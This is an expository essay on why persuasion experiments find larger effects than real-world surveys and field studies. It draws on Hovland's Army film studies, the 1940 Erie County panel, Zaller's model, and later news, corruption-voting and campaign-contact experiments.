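# Persuasion under forced exposure and in competitive information environments

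## Hovland's puzzle: large effects in experiments, small effects in surveys

Persuasion researchers have tended to find sizeable changes of opinion in experiments but small ones in surveys of real campaigns. In an experiment, the researcher decides who receives a message and compares those people with similar people who did not receive it. In a survey, the researcher asks people what they have read and heard in their ordinary lives and what they think, then looks for a connection. The difference in findings raises the question of how far experimental results apply to ordinary life, including results from recent experiments in which participants converse with an AI chatbot and report their opinions soon afterwards.

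The Yale psychologist Carl Hovland gave the classic statement of the mismatch in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959). He wrote that in a number of experiments, a third to a half of the audience or more changed their opinions after a communication. He contrasted these results with the best-known campaign survey of the time, a study of the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio, where by his account only about 5 per cent of respondents changed their political position.

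The experiments in this comparison used forced exposure, in which the researcher assigns people to receive a message and keeps them with it, so that exposure is nearly complete. Today the usual form is the survey experiment, in which the researcher randomly assigns a message within a questionnaire and usually measures opinion minutes later. In a field experiment, the researcher randomly assigns attempts to reach people in their ordinary lives, such as letters or visits, and measures the outcome there too. In daily life, people choose which messages to see and whether to see any, which is called selective exposure.

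### The Army film experiments

Hovland had run persuasion experiments himself. Early in the Second World War, the US Army asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for films that would explain the war to recruits, many of whom knew little about the events that led to it. Capra made a series of seven, *Why We Fight*, each about 50 minutes long. The Army expected the films to teach facts, and the facts to make men more willing to serve. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), which Hovland wrote with Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, reports the effects of four of the films on men's knowledge and their willingness to serve.

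Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, describe the test of one film, *The Battle of Britain*. The researchers matched whole companies of soldiers on age, region of birth and Army test scores. At one camp 2,100 men filled in a questionnaire, half of them saw the film, and all of them filled in a second questionnaire a week later. The researchers repeated the procedure with 900 men at another camp. With another 1,200 men they left out the first questionnaire, in case it had itself influenced the answers, and compared the men who had seen the film with those who had not. Some of the men answered after nine weeks instead of one.

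The men did not know that the researchers were testing the film. They believed they were taking part in a general survey of soldiers' opinions, and the researchers added some questions only to hide the survey's purpose. The men answered anonymously in their mess halls, with no officers present. To explain why the same men had to answer twice, the researchers printed "REVISED" in large type on the second version.

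| Answer | Control group | Film group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: German bombers missed British planes on the ground because the British had scattered them | 21% | 78% | 57 points |
| Interpretation: determined British resistance was the reason no invasion succeeded | 48% | 70% | 22 points |
| Interpretation: the air raids were an attempt to invade and conquer England | 43% | 58% | 15 points |
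| Motivation: would rather join the fighting overseas | 38% | 41% | 3 points |
| Motivation: unconditional surrender is important | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

A difference of six points was enough to rule out chance. General attitudes to the British hardly changed. The gap was seven points on whether the British were doing all they could to win the war, and two or three points on several similar questions. The other films produced a similar pattern.

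These experiments are therefore an awkward example of a large experimental effect. The men could not leave, the films were expensive and well made, and the share who knew a given fact could nearly quadruple. Opinions that followed closely from the films' content also shifted a good deal. But although forced exposure guaranteed that the men received the message, the researchers found no effect on their willingness to fight, which was the purpose of the programme.

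Hovland and his colleagues offered a possible reason. Newspapers, radio and newsreels had covered many of the same themes before the men entered the Army, and the films even reused newsreel footage. Exposure to similar or opposing messages before a study begins is called pretreatment, and it leaves less opinion for the study to move. Where pretreatment is heavy, the control group has in effect already received the message. A small difference between the groups then shows that one more film added little, but not how much the earlier coverage had changed opinions. Few recruits would have read about where the Royal Air Force parked its planes, so on that question the film had little earlier coverage to compete with. The explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers could not test it, and Lowery and De Fleur list other explanations the researchers considered, including family pressure and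 the fear of death.

### The Erie County panel

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet carried out the Erie County study, published as *The People's Choice*, to see how voters came to choose between Franklin Roosevelt and his Republican challenger, Wendell Willkie. Erie County had about 43,000 inhabitants, and its vote had stayed close to the national vote in every presidential election of the century. In May 1940 interviewers called at every fourth house, and from about 3,000 people the team drew four matched samples of 600.

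The researchers interviewed one sample, the main panel, every month from May to November. Seven interviews about an election might themselves change how a person votes, so they interviewed each of the other three samples only once during the campaign, in July, August or October, and compared the answers with the panel's from the same month. They found few differences. The panel gave them a record of the same people before, during and after their decisions, which a single survey cannot provide.

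About half of the panel had already made up their minds in May, before either party had named its candidate. Lowery and De Fleur report that about 28 per cent of the panel were undecided and settled late, 15 per cent left their first choice and came back to it, and 8 per cent switched to the other candidate. Much of this could be predicted from an index the researchers built from wealth, religion and whether a person lived in town or country, none of which a campaign could change. In the most Republican category, which would typically include rich Protestant farmers, 74 per cent of voters chose Willkie, while 83 per cent of those in the most Democratic category chose Roosevelt. The campaign's most common effect was to give people who had already decided reasons to keep their choice. It turned a leaning into a decision for about 14 per cent.

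The 8 per cent does not match Hovland's 5. *The Great Divide* (Mutz, 2012) also gives 8 per cent as the share who changed their minds between May and November. But *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957) counted reinforcement in Erie County as about ten times as common as conversion, and since reinforcement covered a little over half of the voters, this implies a figure near 5. The two numbers probably rest on different definitions of a changed voter. Hovland's comparison holds with either, though neither is an effect in the experimental sense, because there was no comparison group without a campaign and some of those people might have switched anyway.

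There is reason to think that many of them did. According to Mutz, the few who changed had paid very little attention to political media, so it is hard to credit the campaign with persuading them. The heaviest users of political news were the most interested and the most partisan, and they rarely changed. The panel members also mentioned conversations about politics more often than anything on the radio or in print. The researchers had not planned to study conversation and added questions about it during the study. From the answers they developed the idea of a two-step flow, in which a minority of attentive "opinion leaders" follow the media and pass on what they learn, with their own interpretation, to people who do not.

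Findings of this kind led to the thesis of minimal effects, whose best-known advocate was Joseph Klapper. Klapper argued that mass communication is seldom a sufficient cause of effects on its audience. It works through other influences, such as existing opinions and the groups a person belongs to, and these normally favour what the person already thinks. Change comes when those influences are absent or when they favour change themselves. The thesis was more guarded than its name suggests, since Klapper allowed for some direct effects and described reinforcement as the dominant result where the media carried material for both sides. That condition matters because a campaign with two sides can leave overall opinion unchanged even when both sides are persuading people.

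### The differences Hovland listed

Hovland attributed the gap to differences between the two kinds of study, emphasizing the audience most. An experimenter measures a message's effect on everyone in the room, including people who start out opposed to it. A party's election broadcast mostly reaches that party's supporters, so a survey of its listeners largely covers people who already agreed and had little room to move further in the speaker's direction. The Erie County data fit this explanation well. Even in the last twelve days of the campaign, only 54 per cent of respondents had heard a political talk on the radio and 51 per cent had read a front-page campaign story, and these were largely the same people.

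Those percentages also limit how much of the gap can be explained by people not hearing the campaign. If a third to a half of a captive audience changes, and about half of the public hears some of a campaign, then the campaign should still change 17 to 25 per cent of the public. The Erie County figure was 5 or 8 per cent. Most of the remaining shortfall has to come from who the listeners were and from the other differences on Hovland's list.

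Experimenters also usually test one communication, while survey researchers evaluate a whole campaign lasting months. A campaign can have a smaller effect than a single communication, despite containing many more messages, because some of those messages are weak and others come from the opponent. Experimenters mostly study uncontested exposure, in which people receive one side's case with no opposing message at or near the same time. In an election, such exposure doesn't last long.

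Experiments and surveys also differ in when they measure effects. Experimenters tend to measure soon after the message, while a voter interviewed in November may have heard the decisive speech in August. If effects decay, meaning that they shrink with time after exposure, the earlier measurement finds a larger effect. Hovland did not treat decay as a law, and the Army studies had found exceptions. Hovland and Weiss (1951) describe opinion changes that were larger some time after the message than immediately after it, which is known as the sleeper effect. One hypothesis is that people discount a message at first because they suspect the speaker's motives, and later remember the argument better than they remember who made it. The Army experiments also waited a week before measuring, so immediate measurement does not explain their large effects on knowledge.

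Experiments often took place in classrooms, where the message had some of the authority of the teacher or the university, and listeners had less reason to look for a motive. A voter at home knows that a party broadcast comes from a party. The Erie County researchers gave this as one reason why conversation had more influence than the radio, since people discounted obvious campaign material but not what a neighbour said. The experimental setting can also reduce a message's effect. A soldier ordered by the Army to watch a film about why he should fight has good reason to suspect that the film is meant to persuade him.

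People in experiments usually don't discuss the message, or at least not before they answer the questions. After a broadcast, they talk to family and friends. Hovland treated this talk as a separate influence on survey results. It can weaken or strengthen a message's effect, depending on whom people talk to. Most people have friends who think much as they do, so talk tends to return those who are wavering to the views they share with their friends. Klapper cites an experiment by Harold Kelley and Edmund Volkart in which people were more likely to reject a message that went against the norms of a group they belonged to. This tendency seemed stronger among those who valued their membership. But when a message fits the group's norms, talk can spread it to people who never heard it, as the two-step flow implies.

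The remaining difference is the kind of issue studied. Experimenters deliberately pick topics on which opinion can move, because a study in which nothing changes cannot show whether one version of a message works better than another. Survey researchers study issues that matter to the public, such as which party should govern, and people have long experience with these issues and strong commitments on them. (Experimenters also tended to use students, who were easy to recruit, while surveys sampled the general population.) The Army films provide the best available evidence that the issue matters, because the contrast appears within one experiment. The same men saw the same film and answered on the same day, yet the effect ranged from 57 points on a factual question to 2 or 3 points on motivation. Neither selective exposure nor delay can explain that gap, though pretreatment might explain some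 of it.

Later critics also found fault with the surveys themselves. Iyengar and Simon (2000), in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, point out that survey researchers rely on people's own inaccurate reports of what they saw. In one set of experiments, more than half of the participants could not recall an advertisement about 30 minutes after seeing it. Other people report exposure they never had. These errors shrink the estimated effect. For example, if the errors are random and only 60 per cent of the variation in reported exposure is real, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6.

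Mutz doubts that this explains much, because measures of exposure are no less reliable than the measures of opinion they are supposed to predict, and survey researchers do detect political learning with equally noisy measures. The comparison with opinion measures is weak, since random noise in the outcome makes an estimate less precise but doesn't shrink it. The point about learning is harder to answer, but the Army results suggest a partial reply. Effects on knowledge are so much larger to begin with that they can shrink considerably and still be detected.

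Self-selection can bias survey estimates more than faulty memory does. Iyengar and Simon cite the 1992 election, when survey respondents who remembered a negative advertisement were more likely to say they would vote. But interested citizens both vote and remember advertisements. Once analysts allowed for this, people who recalled negative advertisements appeared less likely to vote. Survey estimates can therefore be too high or too low, and neither Hovland's small survey effects nor his large experimental effects are a pure measure of influence.

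Hovland concluded that the two bodies of results did not contradict each other. An experimenter measures what a message does to people who receive it under given conditions, while a survey researcher measures how much the public changed amid communication of all kinds. The experimenter can find that a third of people changed their opinions and the survey researcher that a twentieth did, and both can be correct. Hovland favored neither method and wanted researchers to use them together. However, he gave at least six plausible explanations for the gap, and a list of explanations does not show how much each one contributes. To find out, a researcher has to change one condition and hold the others constant. Later researchers try to do this by comparing the same message in a survey and in the field, and by running experiments that let participants choose what to watch.

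### Reach, acceptance and opposition

The political scientist John Zaller later put the core of the problem into a short formula. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) he treated opinion change as two events in sequence. A person must first receive a message, in the sense of being exposed to it and taking it in, and must then accept it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept given receipt)

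Zaller tied both terms to political awareness, meaning how closely a person follows politics. Aware people receive more messages, but they are also better at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their outlook. Because these tendencies have opposite effects on persuasion, a message often changes the most minds among people of middling awareness. The following example uses invented numbers and three groups of equal size.

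| Awareness | Receive the message | Accept it if they receive it | Change in ordinary life | Change under forced exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% | 4% | 40% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Average | 50% | 25% | 7.8% | 25% |

Forced exposure sets the receiving column to 100 per cent for everyone. The experimenter then finds that 25 per cent change, and finds the most change in the group that would hardly ever hear the message outside. It is tempting to correct for this by multiplying the experimental result by the share of people who receive the message, which gives 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent. The true figure is 7.8, because the people most likely to receive the message are the hardest to move. In general,

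average change = average receipt × average acceptance + covariance of receipt and acceptance

where the covariance is negative if keen receivers are reluctant accepters. Here it is minus 4.7 points. This is Hovland's argument about self-selected audiences in arithmetical form. With a different audience the covariance could be positive: people who seek out advice because they are undecided may be both likely to receive it and ready to take it.

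Three quantities follow from the formula, and many disputes about persuasion come from confusing them. Reach is the share of a target population that actually receives the message. The effect among the exposed is the average change caused in people who actually receive it. In the table that is 7.8 divided by 0.5, or about 16 per cent, which is well below the 25 per cent from forced exposure. The intent-to-treat effect is the average change over everyone a persuader tried to reach, including those who never received the message. If a message does nothing to people who do not receive it, then

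intent-to-treat effect = reach × effect among the exposed

The condition fails when recipients pass the message on to their friends, in which case the product understates the total.

Suppose a campaign's message raises support for a ballot measure by 10 points among voters who receive it. An experiment that showed the message to people typical of these recipients and surveyed them immediately would measure an effect of 10 points. In a city of 100,000 voters, the message reaches 5 per cent, or 5,000 people, and wins over 500 of them, so the intent-to-treat effect is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If half of the effect lasts until polling day, 250 new supporters remain and the effect is 0.25 points. This is a fortieth of the experimental effect, even though nobody argued against the measure and the message initially worked as well on its recipients as it did in the experiment.

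An effect of that size is very hard to detect. With support near 50 per cent and the usual standards of statistical certainty, a researcher needs about 400 people in each group to detect a difference of 10 points, but about 630,000 to detect a difference of 0.25 points, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample. The effect would not show up in a survey of 600 voters, or even 60,000. Mutz mentions lack of statistical power as one possible reason why campaign researchers find so little.

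Now let the opponents of the measure run a campaign of their own. If r stands for reach and a for the effect among the exposed, the net effect of sides A and B is

net effect = r_A a_A − r_B a_B

and if a share d of each side's effect survives until the vote,

net effect = d_A r_A a_A − d_B r_B a_B

With an equal opponent, the result is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Five hundred people have changed their minds at some point because of side A and five hundred because of side B, but the count on polling day is the same as if neither side had campaigned. If B's message arrives on the last day and all of its effect survives, the sum is 0.25 − 0.5, and A loses a quarter of a point despite having an equally good message and an equal audience. The subtraction is a simplification because the two effects may not be independent. Someone who has heard A's argument may be better prepared to resist B's.

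The fall from 10 points to 0.5 is dilution, in which the average effect in a population drops because many people never receive the message or barely attend to it. The fall from 0.25 to zero is cancellation, in which each side's message works but the two effects offset each other, leaving little net change. A persuader can counter dilution by reaching more people, but when messages cancel, extra reach helps only if the opponent does not match it. If both sides in the example reached every voter, each would have an effect of 10 points on its own, but the net result would still be zero.

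The study design also determines whether a researcher measures one campaign's effect or the net effect of both. In a randomised field experiment on A's message, the treatment and control groups both see B's advertisements, so the comparison between them excludes the direct effect of those advertisements. The experimenter finds A's effect of 0.25 points whether or not B is campaigning. A small effect in such an experiment therefore cannot come from simple cancellation, though B's arguments may have made people less receptive to A's. A researcher who uses only polls sees the net result, and cannot tell whether both campaigns were effective and offset each other or neither had any effect.

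The Erie County panel falls between these cases. Because the interviewers followed individuals, they counted a voter who moved to Willkie and another who moved to Roosevelt as two changes, where a poll would have shown none. Cancellation between voters therefore cannot explain why they found that only 8 per cent converted, but cancellation within each voter might. Someone who heard a persuasive speech from each side in the same month, and ended where he began, would have looked unmoved in every interview. The 15 per cent who left their candidate and returned suggest that there was more of this movement than the conversion figure shows. Some of what the researchers called reinforcement may have been one side's messages cancelling the effect of the other's.

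Zaller thinks that this kind of cancellation is common. As Mutz describes his argument, each side in a major election has a huge persuasive influence, but these effects appear minimal because the two sides' efforts are roughly equal. On this view, if one side stopped advertising, the other would win by a landslide. In the worked example, the other side gains only a quarter of a point if one side goes silent, because dilution and decay had reduced both effects before they offset each other. A landslide follows only if each side's effect is still large after those losses.

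Elections in which one candidate far outspends the other should settle the matter, and Zaller has studied such races for the House of Representatives. Mutz finds them hard to interpret because the candidate with more money was usually more popular to begin with, and because in such races simply making a name familiar can win votes without changing anyone's opinion.

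## The same messages tested in survey experiments and in the field

Hovland compared experiments and surveys that used different messages, audiences and issues. Later researchers tested the same message, or close copies of it, both under controlled conditions and in ordinary life. They have usually found a smaller effect in ordinary life, but the reduction ranges from about a third of the effect to all of it. Effects on factual knowledge shrink less than effects on judgements, and effects on votes shrink the most.

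### News events and newspaper stories

Some announcements are predictable enough for researchers to test their content before the public hears it. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, did this with the 2007 financial report on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and Social Security, the American pension programme. In March they gave randomly chosen members of two national internet samples a short passage, written like a news story, with the years in which the programmes' trustees expected the money to run out, 2018 for Medicare and 2040 for Social Security. They then asked everyone in both samples which programme would run short first and how healthy they thought Medicare's finances were. In the first sample 346 people read the passage and 163 did not, and in the second 201 did and 604 did not.

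The trustees published their report in April, and newspapers and television covered it. Barabas and Jerit then asked the same questions of the people in the first sample who had not read the passage, and of a new group from the second polling firm. They repeated the exercise in 2008, when the government introduced a new citizenship test for immigrants.

People learned from the passages. On Medicare, 61 per cent of readers in the first sample answered correctly, compared with 47 per cent of non-readers. In the second sample, the shares were 58 and 35 per cent, and on the citizenship test they were 40 and 25 per cent. But news coverage made no detectable difference to the public as a whole. The share answering correctly went from 47 to 45 per cent in the first Medicare sample, from 35 to 38 per cent in the second, and from 25 to 26 per cent on the citizenship test.

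Most people had probably missed the news. Each event produced about 50 stories, and only 30 per cent of respondents in the first Medicare sample and 27 per cent in the citizenship study relied mainly on an outlet that carried the relevant facts. Barabas and Jerit therefore measured how much the answers of respondents who relied on those outlets changed and subtracted the change among everyone else, which removes any trend common to both groups. The second Medicare survey had no question about outlets, so they treated college graduates as the exposed group.

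| Outcome | Effect of the survey passage | Effect of news on those likely to have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: Medicare, first sample | 15 points | 13 points |
| Knowledge: Medicare, second sample | 22 points | 9 points |
| Knowledge: citizenship test | 15 points | 11 points |
| Belief: Medicare, first sample | 11 points | 8 points |
| Belief: Medicare, second sample | 4 points | −6 points |
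| Belief: immigrants and jobs | 6 points | 2 points |

The average effect on knowledge was 17 points in the survey experiments and 11 points among people likely to have seen the news. If 30 per cent of the public were likely to have seen it, the average effect across everyone would be about 3 points, too small for samples of this size to detect. On these figures, most of the fall from 17 points to 3 comes from including people who were unlikely to have seen the news, rather than from its smaller effect on those who were likely to have seen it.

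Even the fall from 17 to 11 points may have occurred because some people missed the story, since a person can read a newspaper without seeing every item in it. If two thirds of the people whose outlets carried the facts noticed the story and learned as much from it as the survey respondents learned from the passage, the average effect would also be about 11 points. Barabas and Jerit suspect instead that competing messages weakened the news, because they found a smaller effect even among people whose outlets carried the facts. They also cite a comparison of 22 points against 9, but it comes from the sample in which education was their only indication of who had seen the news, and many graduates would have missed a story that ran for about a week.

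Beliefs, by contrast, moved by 7 points on average after the passages and by 1 after the news. Barabas and Jerit suggest that people think more thoroughly about a passage they have just read in a questionnaire, and so draw conclusions from it that newspaper readers do not. In the Medicare experiments, readers of the passage who thought the programme was in trouble also became more likely to favour making it resemble private insurance. The real announcement did not produce this connection.

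The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on knowledge. Each of the three comparisons had only a 38 to 54 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the survey, although Barabas and Jerit put the chance of missing it in all three at 17 per cent. The survey and field messages were also not identical. The passage on the citizenship test came with a photograph of new citizens taking the oath of allegiance, and the question about beliefs was whether immigrants take jobs from people already in the country. The photograph may have changed those answers more than the text did.

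People choose their own news outlets, so those who saw the coverage may have differed from the rest in other ways. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, avoided this problem by assigning the newspaper at random. They drew 12,000 registered voters from the area around Tallahassee, Florida, who did not subscribe to the local paper, the *Tallahassee Democrat*. They assigned 6,000 to a field experiment and gave half a free Sunday subscription, with a flyer saying the household had won it in a drawing. After two Sundays they mailed a questionnaire to all 6,000, and 1,135 people returned it.

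The researchers invited the other 6,000 to a university computer room, offering 30 dollars each, and 417 came. Half of them read the four most prominent state politics stories from the same two Sunday papers. All 417 then answered the same questions as the field group, mostly in the same few weeks. The stories were about Governor Rick Scott's plans to cut state jobs and make state employees contribute to their pensions, and much of the coverage was hostile.

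In the laboratory, approval of the governor was 23 per cent among readers and 32 per cent among non-readers. In the field, it was 27 per cent among those who got the paper and 26 per cent among those who did not. Support for property and business tax cuts fell by 13 points in the laboratory. In the field it fell by 3 points, which is within the range of chance. Six of the 17 questions showed a statistically significant effect in the laboratory, but none of those six did in the field. The field experiment produced one effect that the laboratory did not, a 6-point fall in the preference for spending cuts over higher taxes.

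The gap was widest where the stories were directly about the subject of the question. The following averages, calculated from the published results, are of the size of each effect, regardless of direction.

| Stories (of four) on the subject | Number of questions | Average effect in the laboratory | Average effect of newspaper delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 3 | 7 points | 1 point |
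| 1 | 3 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 0 | 6 | 2 points | 1 point |

Over all 17 questions, Jerit and colleagues estimate that laboratory effects were about 3 points larger. Some of this difference is noise, because random differences no longer average out to zero when researchers ignore the direction of an effect, and they are larger in a sample of 417 than in one of 1,135. The bottom row gives a rough idea of the amount of noise, since stories that never mention a subject should not affect opinion about it. But noise cannot explain the 7-point gap in the top row.

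The researchers used the same text in the laboratory and in the field, but people encountered it differently. Laboratory participants saw four articles on a screen and were asked to read them, while households received a whole Sunday paper, which they could throw away. Recipients were more likely to say they were following the coming legislative session, so some of them evidently read the paper, but nobody knows how many read the four stories.

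Jerit and colleagues argue that the different packaging was not the main cause, because the laboratory and field results became more alike when they looked only at the 448 field respondents who replied in the first week. Three of the four significant differences between laboratory and field were no longer significant. But differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample, and a 10-point gap that was barely significant with all 1,135 field respondents would probably not be significant with 448, even if its size had not changed. The correlation between the laboratory and field effects is better evidence. It rose from 0.21 to 0.43, although with 17 questions that is also imprecise. People who reply promptly may also read their post and their newspaper more carefully.

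People did not always take in the text they were shown. One of the laboratory stories mentioned the state's 3.6-billion-dollar shortfall, but its readers were no better than the other participants at giving the size of the deficit (33 per cent against 36). These articles were 9 to 18 paragraphs long, whereas the Medicare passage gave two dates in a few sentences. A survey experiment with a short text therefore conveys its content more completely than a laboratory session with realistic articles.

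### Corruption and the vote

The largest gap between experiments and ordinary life concerns corrupt politicians. A typical survey experiment uses a vignette, a short description of an invented case. Researchers describe a mayor who is standing for re-election, tell some respondents that he took bribes, and ask how likely they would be to vote for him. Corrupt politicians lost a lot of support in such experiments in countries as different as Sweden, Moldova and Peru, and they lost the most in Brazil.

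Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019), in *Norms versus Action*, ran both a survey experiment and a field experiment in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco during the 2016 local elections. A state auditing court there examines each mayor's accounts and recommends that the local legislature approve or reject them. It usually rejects accounts for breaches such as overspending on salaries or failing to fund pensions, and less often on clear evidence of theft. The researchers interviewed 3,200 voters in 47 municipalities, including all seven where a mayor with rejected accounts was running again.

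Two to three weeks before the election, interviewers gave some of these voters a flier with the court's decision on their own mayor and summarised it aloud. Two to four weeks after the election, they returned and asked how people had voted. To make it easier to answer honestly, they had people put printed ballots with the candidates' names and photographs in an envelope. In municipalities where the court had rejected the accounts, the flier's effect on votes for the mayor was almost exactly zero.

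In the same seven municipalities, the researchers described an imaginary "Mayor Carlos" to voters who had not received the flier. The description credited him with economic growth and better health and transport services. The researchers also told some of these voters that the court had rejected his accounts, which reduced the share willing to vote for him by 44 percentage points.

The field comparison is based on 818 voters, so it could have missed an effect of several points, but not one close to 44. The causes behind the weak effects of the Florida newspapers can explain little of the gap. The interviewers delivered the flier in person and explained it, which left little room for dilution. Decay is also an unlikely explanation, because an earlier pilot study with 2,000 people found no effect even when the researchers asked about voting intentions immediately after giving the information.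 Most voters had not already heard the news either, since 59 per cent of those in the municipalities with rejected accounts believed before the experiment that the court had approved them.

The wording differed slightly. At the court's request, the flier did not name the mayor, and it gave no reason for the rejection. The interviewers had made up for most of this just beforehand by asking about the mayor by name and explaining that the court generally rejects accounts when it finds serious problems in the administration of the budget. They said nothing comparable to the praise for Carlos, but earlier vignette experiments in Brazil had found that voters punish incompetent mayors for corruption almost as much as competent ones.

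The main remaining difference is that voters judged a real mayor in the field and an invented one in the survey. Boas and colleagues stress that in real elections voters care more about jobs and health services than about a mayor's accounts, and that in many small towns they have long-standing loyalties to, or grudges against, the families that dominate politics.

New information may also change a voter's opinion of a politician less when she already knows more about him. Suppose she judges politicians by averaging everything she knows about them, counting each good fact as +1 and each bad fact as −1. She knows three good things about Carlos, so his score is 1, and the court's decision lowers it to 0.5. She knows 30 good things and 10 bad things about her own mayor, so his score is 0.5, and the same decision lowers it only to about 0.46. The drop is more than ten times as large for Carlos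 because the decision is one of four facts she knows about him but only one of 41 she knows about her mayor.

Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, found a gap like the one in Pernambuco after combining the results of many experiments in which researchers told people about politicians' corruption. Corrupt candidates lost zero percentage points on average in the field experiments and about 32 in the survey experiments. The two groups of studies differ in country, message and type of corruption. But Boas and colleagues found an even wider gap in Brazil with almost the same message, so differences between messages are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in Incerti's averages.

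Incerti attributes the differing results to both methods. People in surveys want to appear respectable, and they give up nothing by rejecting an imaginary politician. In field experiments, the information may be weak or may never reach the voter. Incerti therefore does not treat zero as the true effect of corruption news, and suggests that experimenters add a trade-off to the survey question. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare candidates who differ in several ways, so rejecting the corrupt one may mean giving up a policy or party they like. The choice is still imaginary, but it is closer to the one voters face.

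An average of zero can also include effects in both directions. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, by Chong, De La O and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Mexico in which information about corruption reduced support for the incumbent party. According to Boas and colleagues, it reduced support for the opposition even more, so the incumbents did not lose ground to their rivals. In another Mexican experiment, telling voters about misused public funds raised the incumbent party's vote share by 3 points, according to *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations*, a summary by EGAP, a network of governance researchers. These voters already had a low and fairly accurate opinion of the party's honesty, and on average the information did not change it. This resembles pretreatment, because voters had already taken the misconduct into account.

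More recent work on Brazil suggests that responses also differ by income. *Corruption and the Voter's Decision* (de Figueiredo 2025) found that low-income voters responded to court rulings about candidates' misconduct, while higher-income voters did not. An average over both groups would understate the response of low-income voters and overstate that of higher-income voters.

### Campaign contact

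Voters also stay loyal to politicians they know in cases that don't involve corruption. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. The experiments tested American campaigns' attempts to win votes through methods such as home visits, phone calls, letters and advertisements. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election is zero.

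The researchers did find persuasion under some conditions. Campaigns changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opponent invested heavily in identifying voters who would object to those positions. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had disappeared by the time people voted. Campaigns could also persuade voters in primaries and ballot measure elections, where voters are not choosing between a Republican and a Democrat.

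These exceptions help explain the average. In a general election, most voters get much of what they want to know from the party label, and by the last weeks they have learned most of the rest from the campaign, so one more visit from a canvasser adds little. In a primary, or months before the vote, people have less information and a message can still change their choice. The early effects also show that a survey experiment in the spring could accurately measure opinion that week but still be a misleading forecast of the result in November.

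Randomised experiments like these measure what one more contact adds to a campaign already under way, not what would happen if a party stopped campaigning altogether. The idea that opposing campaigns simply cancel each other out therefore cannot explain the zero effect. Kalla and Broockman also did not pair each field experiment with a survey experiment on the same message, so their results cannot show how much of a given survey effect disappears in the field.

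### How results can agree on order and differ on size

A broader review suggests that experiments are a better guide to ordinary life than these comparisons imply. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) examined twelve sets of laboratory and field results and found that they largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the numbers. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

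The rank correlation between survey and field effects can be high even when the field effects are much smaller. Suppose three messages move opinion by 12, 8 and 4 points in a survey, and conditions outside the survey reduce each effect to a tenth. The field effects are then 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 points. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but using the survey effects to predict the field effects would give estimates ten times too large. A campaign could therefore rely on the survey to pick the best of the three messages, but not to judge whether that message is worth the money.

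Messages keep their survey ranking in the field only if they all lose about the same proportion of their effect. In Barabas and Jerit's results, effects on knowledge kept about 65 per cent of their size among people likely to have seen the news, while effects on beliefs kept about 14 per cent. At those rates, a message that teaches a fact to 10 per cent of people in a survey would teach it to 6.5 per cent of that audience, but one that changes the beliefs of 15 per cent would change those of only about 2 per cent, which reverses the ranking. Survey rankings are therefore more reliable for comparing arguments on one question than for comparing effects on different kinds of outcome.

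Survey experiments are more likely to match the direction of field effects than their ranking by size, but they can get the direction wrong too. In Barabas and Jerit's study, the survey and news effects on knowledge had the same sign in all three comparisons, and the effects on beliefs had the same sign in two of three. The one reversal was small enough to be chance. When true field effects are close to zero, sampling error alone will give many of the estimates the wrong sign and scramble their ranking. This may be why Jerit and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 across their 17 pairs of survey and field effects.

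Their newspaper study is one of the twelve in Coppock and Green's review, but few of the others concern persuasion. Many come from economics, on subjects such as work under different rates of pay, splitting a restaurant bill and giving to charity. Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, so those choices have real consequences in the laboratory as they do outside it, whereas choices in the corruption vignettes have none. Agreement between laboratory and field results in economics is therefore weak evidence that a survey about an imaginary election predicts what happens in a real one. Coppock and Green also warn that researchers had put the pairs together ad hoc and that selective reporting and publication could distort the correlation.

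### Separating the causes

Each of these comparisons changes more than one factor, but the factors differ between studies, so some studies can rule out causes that others cannot.

| Comparison | Message | Exposure in ordinary life | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barabas and Jerit | Same main facts, different text and pictures | Uncertain; inferred from news outlet or education | Same questions |
| Jerit and colleagues | Same stories, but inside a whole newspaper | Delivery nearly certain, reading unknown | Same questions |
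| Boas and colleagues | Same court decision, slightly different wording | Nearly certain | Intended vote on an imaginary mayor; reported vote on a real one |
| Incerti | Different from study to study | Varies | Mostly imaginary votes against real ones |

The first two rows are mainly about exposure and attention, but the third shows that a very large gap can remain even when exposure is nearly complete. Applying one correction, such as multiplying by reach, to all three would be a mistake, because in Pernambuco it would have left most of the 44-point gap.

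Demand effects, which occur when participants guess the purpose of a study and adjust their answers to suit it, are harder to isolate. Participants in the Florida laboratory had ample opportunity to guess the purpose. They had made an appointment, signed a consent form for a study of political attitudes and read four stories unfavourable to the governor before answering a question about the governor. Jerit and colleagues expected demand effects to be greatest where the link between story and question was most obvious, and the laboratory effects were largest there. But genuine persuasion would produce the same pattern, since a story about the governor should change opinions of the governor more than opinions of immigration.

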